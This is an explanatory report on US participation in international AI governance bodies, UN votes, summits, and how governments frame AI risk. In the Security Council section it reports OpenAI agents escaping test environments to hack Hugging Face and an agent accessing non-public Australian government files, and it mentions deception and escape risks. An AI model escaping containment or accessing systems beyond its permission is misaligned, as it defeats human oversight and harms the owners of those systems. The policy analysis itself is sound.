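# Should the United States Join International AI Governance Bodies? The Positions, the Framing of AI Risk, and the Evidence

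## What the international AI bodies are and what joining one would involve

International AI governance bodies are the organizations, forums and agreements through which governments study artificial intelligence (AI), discuss it, or set common rules for it. Most are new. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental AI principles in 2019, and the United Nations created its own AI bodies only in August 2025. The United States helped found several of the smaller bodies. Since 2025 it has opposed those open to every country, but it has stayed in the smaller groups and started one of its own, the supply-chain group Pax Silica. On November 19, 2026, President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet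 Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

"Global governance" can mean a yearly discussion or a world regulator, and people on both sides of the argument use the phrase without specifying which. No world regulator for AI exists. The United Nations' *FAQ* on its two AI bodies states that neither regulates or enforces anything.

### Universal bodies, small groups and bilateral deals

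An arrangement is multilateral when three or more states coordinate their conduct under agreed principles. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, takes this definition from the political scientist John Ruggie and distinguishes AI frameworks with restricted membership from universal ones.

A universal body is open to every state. One example is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 UN members can take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lets the forum meet for up to two days a year and lists subjects for discussion, from safe AI systems to open-source software. The forum does not cover military AI.

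A small-group body admits only chosen members. One example is the G7, which consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2023 it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. By Natorski's count, 54 states and the European Union had joined the process's Friends Group, and most of them are not G7 members.

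In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms grows* reports. The deal is bilateral, so no other country has a say in it.

The size of a body's membership is a poor guide to whether what it produces is legally binding. The UN forum has the widest membership, and it produces discussion and summaries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, wrote a binding AI treaty and opened it to countries worldwide.

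### Degrees of participation

A government can take part in at least six ways. From roughly least to most demanding, it can attend meetings, endorse a declaration, vote to create a body, supply money or experts, sign and ratify a treaty, or accept inspection.

Attendance does not commit a government to anything. The United States did not attend when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. For the first full session the following July, the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) classes this as participation "at the working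 level". Even participation at this level has some value, because the co-chairs of the 2027 session must consult governments to reach common understandings on priorities for AI governance, and a government that attends can argue over the wording.

A country that endorses a political commitment puts its name to a declaration that has no legal force. Other governments and critics at home can still quote the declaration later, which is probably why diplomats fight over single phrases. When G7 digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports that the ministers compromised by keeping the subject in the text but addressing only energy consumption. The United States agreed to that version, though it had refused to endorse the declaration of the February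 2025 Paris summit, one of a series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

A government that loses a UN vote keeps the same access as other governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence and make no rules. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on their appointment and lost 117 to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The experts took up their posts, and their reports go to every member state at the same time, including the two that voted no.

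Membership costs little. A country that joins the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, pays €20,000 a year. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, an applicant must also adhere to the OECD's AI principles, show an active role in responsible AI, and be able to nominate qualified experts. Existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it. The UN bodies charge no such dues. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions.

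The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so having two Americans on the panel does not make the US government a participant. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, by contrast, are government bodies, which compare methods for testing AI models. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its testing center takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

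Joining a treaty is a larger step and takes two stages. A government first signs to show that it intends to join. It then ratifies the treaty after approval at home (for a formal US treaty, by two-thirds of the Senate), which makes the treaty legally binding on it. The United States helped draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as an observer. According to Natorski, states held the most sensitive talks behind closed doors at American request. The Biden administration signed the convention in 2024, but it does not bind the United States without ratification.

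Joining a body with inspection powers would demand the most of a member country. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and some scholars want an AI equivalent. Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, some meant to enforce standards or restrictions. These remain proposals, and no existing AI body sends inspectors into laboratories or data centers.

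People arguing about "joining" often fail to distinguish between these steps. Critics who fear that foreign officials will control American laboratories are worried about binding rules or inspection, and a two-day meeting in Geneva involves neither. Supporters who expect membership to prevent a disaster are usually also counting on binding rules or inspection, since a discussion forum cannot stop a dangerous system. A government does not have to take the steps in order. The United States voted against the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, then sent a speaker to hear the Panel present its report in July.

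Countries can also leave international bodies to different degrees. In January 2026, Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 international organizations. For UN entities, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, defines withdrawal as ceasing to participate in or fund them as far as the law permits. The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does for climate science roughly what the Scientific Panel does for AI. It does not include the OECD, GPAI, the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, though the order left the wider review of memberships open.

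### The main bodies and the American position

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Body | What it can do | Does it bind? | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel (UN) | Publish a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI | No | Voted against appointing its members |
| Global Dialogue (UN) | Host a yearly discussion for all UN members | No | Objects to it, but took part at working level in July 2026 |
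| OECD with GPAI | Set AI principles, pool experts, publish analysis | No | Member, on the OECD's own list |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Invite organizations to report how they manage AI risks | No | Takes part as a G7 member |
| Network of government testing institutes | Agree on good practice for testing AI models | No | Founding member, according to NIST |
| AI summit series | Bring leaders together and issue declarations | No | No membership to hold; endorsed the 2023 declaration, refused the 2025 one |
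| Council of Europe AI convention | Set legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Signed in 2024, not ratified |
| Pax Silica | Coordinate supply chains for chips, minerals and energy | No | Founder and leader |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China's proposal) | Serve as a platform for cooperation on AI, with headquarters planned in Shanghai | Has a founding agreement; no binding AI rules announced | Outside it |

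The United States can do less in an international body than its formal membership suggests, as in the testing network. The network's first best-practice guide, completed in summer 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks and comparing results. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, still lists the United States as a member of the network. Yet the American testing center, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

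The Hiroshima process is similarly modest. Companies and other organizations voluntarily report how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information, following the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct. The first round in 2025 yielded 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. G7 digital ministers, including the American one, commended a revised version in their May 2026 declaration. The G7 leaders did not mention the process in their own texts a few weeks later.

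The AI summits have no members. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each host government sets the agenda and that the secretariat is ad hoc. They want something more durable. For now, the US government has to decide whether to send people to the next summit and whether to endorse the outcome.

Pax Silica is a governance body only in a loose sense, because it deals mainly with who can supply chips, minerals and energy, and much less with what AI systems might do. Seven countries signed its nonbinding declaration in December 2025. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2026) reports that by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. China's alternative is at an earlier stage. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29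 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

Several of these positions could change in 2027. The United States takes over the G7 presidency, and past presidencies, especially Japan's, strongly influenced how far the group went on AI. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May. The General Assembly may then decide, as part of a wider review of its digital commitments, whether the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel continue in their present form.

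### Terms for risk, and five views

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Unlike other disasters, these would be impossible to recover from.

A catastrophic risk is one of very large but survivable harm, such as mass deaths from an engineered pathogen. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, said science cannot rule out catastrophic harm, whether from AI alone or from malicious people using it.

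Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could be an accident contained to one company's network or, if the system is capable enough and people cannot regain control, an existential disaster.

Risk framing means choosing which AI dangers to name, how serious to call them and what remedy to propose. For example, CSIS reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, dismissed existential risk, along with concerns about social equity and climate, as an "ideological fixation" at the UN in September 2025.

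The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, skills and influence over how AI develops. In its first report, the Scientific Panel said the United States accounted for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

Five views compete over what the United States should do:

- Stay out: international bodies would slow American companies and give rivals a say over them.
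- Join the universal bodies: AI risks cross borders, so every country needs a seat, the leading one most of all.
- Work with allies: a small group of similar governments can agree on more, and faster.
- Make narrow deals with China: agreement between the two leading AI powers on a few specific dangers matters more than a wide membership.
- Put fairness and climate first: governance should begin with the AI divide and with the energy and resources that AI consumes.

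People combine these positions. The Trump administration, for example, rejects global governance but builds a group of partners through Pax Silica and talks to Beijing about AI incidents.

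## How the United States went from sponsoring these bodies to opposing them

The United States reversed its position in less than a year. In December 2024 it convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. In September 2025 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke to the same Council and rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as CSIS reports. Trump had taken office in between, but the change of party explains only part of the shift, because his first administration had joined the earliest of these efforts.

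### Joining and sponsoring, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles and welcomed a similar nonbinding set from the G20, a group of large economies. A year later the administration helped found GPAI.

The Biden administration kept these memberships and also addressed AI at larger international meetings. In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a list of measures for governments to adopt, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That November it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report.

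American sponsorship peaked in 2024, when the United States led work on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. The resolution dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems for sustainable development, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on March 21 (Wang, 2026, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*). That September, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. In it they agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the two bodies Washington now opposes.

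Later in 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, voted on a resolution on military AI drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States voted in favor, and the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only North Korea and Russia voted against it.

The declarations and UN resolutions did not bind US AI policy, and the one treaty still needed ratification. The next administration therefore had almost nothing to renounce formally when it changed course.

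### The refusals of 2025

On February 4, 2025, two weeks into his second term, Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to. Later that month, his government declined to endorse the Paris summit declaration, which China signed. But CSIS points out that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance of AI at that point.

On August 26 the General Assembly passed the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and the United States let it through. The UN General Assembly library lists the resolution as "Adopted without vote", and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus. Adoption without a vote means only that no country asked for one, so it is weak evidence of American support. But the American delegation did demand a vote that morning on a routine text about cooperation with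 the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have demanded one on the AI resolution too.

A month later, the United States made its position explicit. Kratsios spoke to the Security Council on September 24, and the next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch.

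The first recorded votes against AI resolutions came that autumn. The Netherlands and South Korea's military AI resolution returned to the First Committee on November 6, and this time the United States opposed it, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the committee vote as 166 to 5, while Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* gives it as 163 to 5. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 167 to 5, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

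The text had changed much less than the American vote. The 2024 version asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI, and the 2025 version arranged three days of informal talks about that report. The United States' *Explanation of vote* objected to any UN effort to assert control over AI but welcomed talks outside the UN on its military use.

The Assembly adopted two related resolutions on the same day over American opposition. One demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. France, Britain and Russia also voted no, so this vote is poor evidence of a specifically American attitude to AI governance. The other resolution encouraged further talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The United States was one of six countries that voted against it, and China abstained.

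The United States still supported some of the UN's work on digital technology. In the statement explaining its vote on military AI, it said it was pleased to join the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution, although it dissociated itself from several paragraphs of the underlying report.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

The review Trump ordered in February 2025 led to the memorandum of January 7, 2026, which listed 66 organizations for withdrawal. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), 35 of these are outside the UN system and 31 are inside it.

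None of the 66 has AI governance as its main purpose. The largest recognizable group deals with climate, energy and nature. Besides the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the list in the Federal Register includes:

- the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries negotiate climate agreements
- the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which assesses research on the loss of species and habitats
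- the International Union for Conservation of Nature
- the International Renewable Energy Agency and the International Solar Alliance
- the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research
- UN Energy, UN Oceans and UN Water

The US departure from the IPCC has some bearing on AI because the UN advisory body that first proposed a scientific panel on AI, in September 2024, used existing UN work on climate change and atomic radiation as models. The United States ordered its exit from the IPCC about five weeks before it voted against the AI panel's members.

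A few other entries on the list touch on digital policy. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries build up their cybersecurity, and UN Trade and Development helps organize a yearly UN forum on the information society. The list does not include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva, or UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Both are UN agencies that helped screen candidates for the Scientific Panel. Trump decided separately to leave UNESCO, the third US exit from the agency, according to NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* (2026).

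The memorandum directed departments to begin leaving "as soon as possible". It is evidence of a decision to leave all 66, but not of when each departure took effect.

### Three decisions in February 2026

The following month brought two refusals and an endorsement.

The first refusal concerned the International AI Safety Report. The US Department of Commerce was named in the first edition, published in January 2025. Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that the United States gave feedback on drafts of the second edition, published in early February 2026, but declined to back the final version. The countries and organizations that nominated members of its advisory panel include China, India, Britain and the European Union, but not the United States (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

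Americans still did much of the work. The writers and senior advisers included researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report mainly lost the official support of the country where most of the leading developers are based. The US government did not say at the time whether it disliked the content or was pulling back from joint documents. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so fear of regulation is not an obvious explanation.

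On February 12 the General Assembly voted on the 40 members of the Scientific Panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside Russia and China, according to AP (2026). Of the UN's 193 members, 117 voted in favor and 72 did not vote, so the result shows American isolation more clearly than universal enthusiasm for the panel.

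The February vote was on the Panel's members. The Assembly had already created the Panel in August, when the United States let the resolution pass. In February the American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. She also called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, an objection that would have applied equally in August. The United Nations reports that at the same meeting, without a vote, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent external body that oversees the UN system.

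A week later the United States endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, although press reports written before its release had expected another refusal. The text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists "USA" as endorser number 86, and also lists China, Russia and Iran. By February 24, 91 countries and organizations had endorsed the declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

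The New Delhi declaration committed its endorsers to very little. It mostly "takes note" of voluntary initiatives on access to AI, skills and scientific research, and it affirms national sovereignty and industry-led voluntary measures. It does not mention the United Nations or use the words "safety", "risk" or "governance". The endorsement shows that the administration does not refuse every multilateral text on AI. Given what the declaration leaves out, it is much weaker evidence that the administration had softened toward the UN bodies.

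### From Geneva to the November votes

The informal talks on military AI that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders met nearby at Évian on the same days and adopted nine declarations, including one on children's online safety that covers AI chatbots.

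Three weeks later, the United States did send working-level officials to the first full session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The Dialogue excludes military matters, which may have made it easier for the United States to attend, though Washington had skipped the launch the year before.

The United States attended in July, but at the Security Council in September 2026 its representative again opposed global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organizations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). That same month, the United States agreed to its AI dialogue with China.

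The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On November 21 the members agreed to work toward an accord by 2028 but left open whether it will be binding. The United States got most of what it wanted by taking part in the talks.

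The United States has one vote and no veto in the General Assembly. A few days later the Assembly's Second Committee, which covers economic and development questions, took up a Russian draft resolution supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Brazil, China and India voted in favor. The draft passed 79 to 57. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

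The 57 votes against the draft probably don't mean that other countries had adopted the American view of the UN's AI bodies. European governments had voted to appoint the Panel nine months earlier. According to a Russian diplomat in CNews, Western delegations mainly resisted the passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop. The draft's sponsors probably also put some of them off. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December 2026.

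The table sets out the main decisions on AI in the General Assembly and its committees.

| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Consensus | Led the resolution |
| Late 2024 | Military AI (First Committee) | 165–2–6 | For |
| August 2025 | Creating the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote | Did not ask for one |
| December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Against |
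| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Against |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointing the Panel's members | 117–2–2 | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue (Second Committee) | 79–57–42 (EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions) | Objected |

### Whether "withdrawal" describes the record

"Withdrawal" is accurate for climate and conservation, where the government ordered its agencies out of the main scientific bodies and the underlying treaty. The word is mostly misleading for AI, because the United States has not formally left any of the main AI bodies.

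The United States has stayed in the universal bodies while opposing them. It could not easily leave the Global Dialogue without leaving the UN, but it can choose whether to attend, and it has attended some meetings and skipped others. It also remains in the ITU and in the weapons convention, where the consensus rule gives it real power over the result.

The United States has mostly stayed in the small groups and cooperated. It remains a member of the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the network of testing institutes, several of which it helped to start. It has also set up Pax Silica with chosen partners and the incident channel with China, both on its own terms.

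"Opposition at the UN and selective membership elsewhere" describes the U.S. position more accurately than "withdrawal", but the type of body does not predict every decision. The United States joined a UN consensus on cybersecurity in the same season that it voted against the military AI text. It refused to endorse the Paris summit declaration but endorsed the next one in New Delhi, though both summits had the same loose format and neither declaration was binding. The U.S. decision on the International AI Safety Report fits the pattern least well, because the report is independent of the UN and makes no rules, and the United States had backed it only a year before.

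## How governments describe AI risk

Governments that agree about the dangers of AI often disagree about what to do about them, so a government's refusal to join an international body is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. This matters most for the United States, whose representatives have mocked warnings about AI at the UN while the government tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

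### Bletchley 2023 and Paris 2025

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and France, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether intended or not. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also raised the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. They did not call the risk existential. In response, they proposed only shared research into the risks and separate national policies.

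Some leaders went further in their own speeches. Two months before Bletchley, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted to the European Parliament a statement by AI researchers and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She wanted an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in October 2023 that humanity could lose control of AI completely in extreme and very unlikely cases, though he told the public not to lose sleep over it.

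France and India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025. Its declaration gave most of its space to access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and open technology. It called for AI to be safe and trustworthy but said little about catastrophe. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke about job losses, biased data, deepfakes and cybersecurity. He mentioned the fear that machines will become more intelligent than people, but replied that humans still control their own future.

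Britain and the United States both refused to endorse the Paris declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text did not adequately address national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. U.S. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

### The Security Council in September 2025

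South Korea convened a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, while it held the council's presidency. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, reliable information during conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI skills and computing power.

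Guterres's strongest warning was about weapons. He said humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm" and called for a binding treaty within a year against lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also said that new tensions between states were arising from large models' energy and water use and from competition for critical minerals. He did not discuss the risk of people losing control of the most advanced civilian systems.

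Bengio, who was then chairing the International AI Safety Report, named three risks: a concentration of power in a few companies or countries, malicious use, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. He said that, at the extreme, AI could operate irreversibly outside anyone's control and endanger all of humanity. He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability is small. He also wanted more safety research, international red lines, and technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

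President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea, who chaired the debate, compared AI to a tiger cub that could grow into either a predator or a companion. He also warned of a "silicon curtain" between countries that have the technology and countries that lack it.

### The Security Council in September 2026

A year later, days before the General Assembly session opened, Guterres called runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). By the UN's count, 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

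Guterres was evidently using "existential" to mean extremely serious, since inequality is not an existential risk in the strict sense. His list is almost the same as the three concerns that Kratsios had dismissed at the Council the year before. Grouping them may help Guterres with governments that care most about climate or fairness, but it probably doesn't help him in Washington, where officials already regarded the three as one ideological package.

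As president of the Security Council, France convened a ministerial meeting on AI on September 23, 2026. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this as its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The subject had become less hypothetical in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

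Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also warned of losing control and asked for common standards. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more wary of alarm. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he said science-fiction imagery and descriptions of AI as if it were human should not drive decisions, and that the biggest risk was powerful AI controlled by only a few companies or countries.

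### What other governments fear and what they propose

France used the strongest imagery of any government at the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). France argued that AI is a matter of international security, and therefore for the Council, because it spreads expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that people can use for harm. Barrot wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese coverage. France's emphasis had changed considerably since the summit it hosted 19 months earlier.

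Britain has moved in the same direction, and its wording grew more urgent over 2026. In July its foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, described AI as the greatest security challenge of the next decade, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). Her successor, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council in September that companies could not be left to prevent disaster on their own. His speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out three steps: rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to what the companies know, and stronger defenses against misuse. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he did not want to be a "doom-monger", according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on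 AI standards*.

By November 30 Burnham sounded more alarmed. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems improve themselves without human direction, in ways people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. This process is known as recursive self-improvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

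- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants to settle common standards in a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a small-group body that includes both the United States and China. The British government, which now gives the most specific warning about loss of control, is not asking for a world regulator either.

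China names a wide range of dangers and rarely ranks them. At the UN Security Council's first AI debate in 2023, it warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Its officials now distinguish "inherent" risks, which arise in the technology itself, from "derived" or secondary risks, which follow from its use. In September 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told the Council that states must stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI, avoid an arms race in military AI and keep the final decision in human hands, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

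Fu also described American policy as a danger. He said exclusive technology clubs that make other countries choose sides would split technical standards and put global security "in serious jeopardy", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. He proposed open-source models, freedom for each country to choose its suppliers, better regulation and cross-border emergency response. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the UN the main channel for AI governance. Some of Fu's proposals would also help Chinese companies sell their products abroad, so it is hard to tell from speeches alone how much weight Beijing gives its safety concerns, though they may be sincere.

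Russia's position at the Council was closer to the American one than to the French. Its deputy ambassador said that humans must keep control of AI but each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua.

The European Union has put its description of AI risk into binding law, in less dramatic terms than von der Leyen used in 2023. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, creates a category of "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The dangers EU lawmakers had in mind include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. Developers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents.

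Developing countries most often raise the danger of exclusion. The Group of 77, a UN coalition of more than 130 developing countries, discussed technology in general at its Havana summit in September 2023. Its leaders expressed concern about the gap between rich and poor countries in producing scientific knowledge, and asked for finance and technology transfer. India expressed a similar view in Paris and at its own summit in New Delhi. But not all members of the group treat catastrophe as secondary. At the 2026 Council meeting, the Liberian ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said the cost of today's hesitation must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

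| Government or group | Danger it stresses | How grave | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Runaway AI, autonomous weapons, unequal access | Existential | Global rules, a weapons treaty, capacity-building |
| France | Loss of control, spread of weapons expertise | Comparable to the atom | Rules written within the UN |
| Britain | Self-improving AI, misuse | A "dangerous tipping point" | Common standards through the G20, independent testing |
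| European Union | Systemic risk from the largest models | Serious enough for binding law | Legal duties on developers |
| China | Misuse, military AI, technology blocs | Serious, seldom ranked | The UN as main channel, open-source models |
| India | Job losses, bias, deepfakes, exclusion | Manageable | Wider access, shared standards |
| Group of 77 | Exclusion from the technology | A threat to development | Finance, skills, technology transfer |

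### The American wording under two presidents

The Biden administration spoke of catastrophic dangers and everyday harms together. In a speech in London on November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said AI-made bioweapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence. She then argued that for an old person, losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm is existential too. Like Guterres later, she extended the word "existential" to harms already happening so that they would get the same attention.

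Biden's executive order of October 2023 took an equally broad view of AI risk, covering fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and models that evade human control through deception. It also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI that the United Nations described as a signature event of the American presidency of the Council. In his statement at the meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, British deputy ambassador James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance.

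Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but his administration still wrote about severe AI dangers. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, acknowledges that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It directs the government to test frontier models for these risks.

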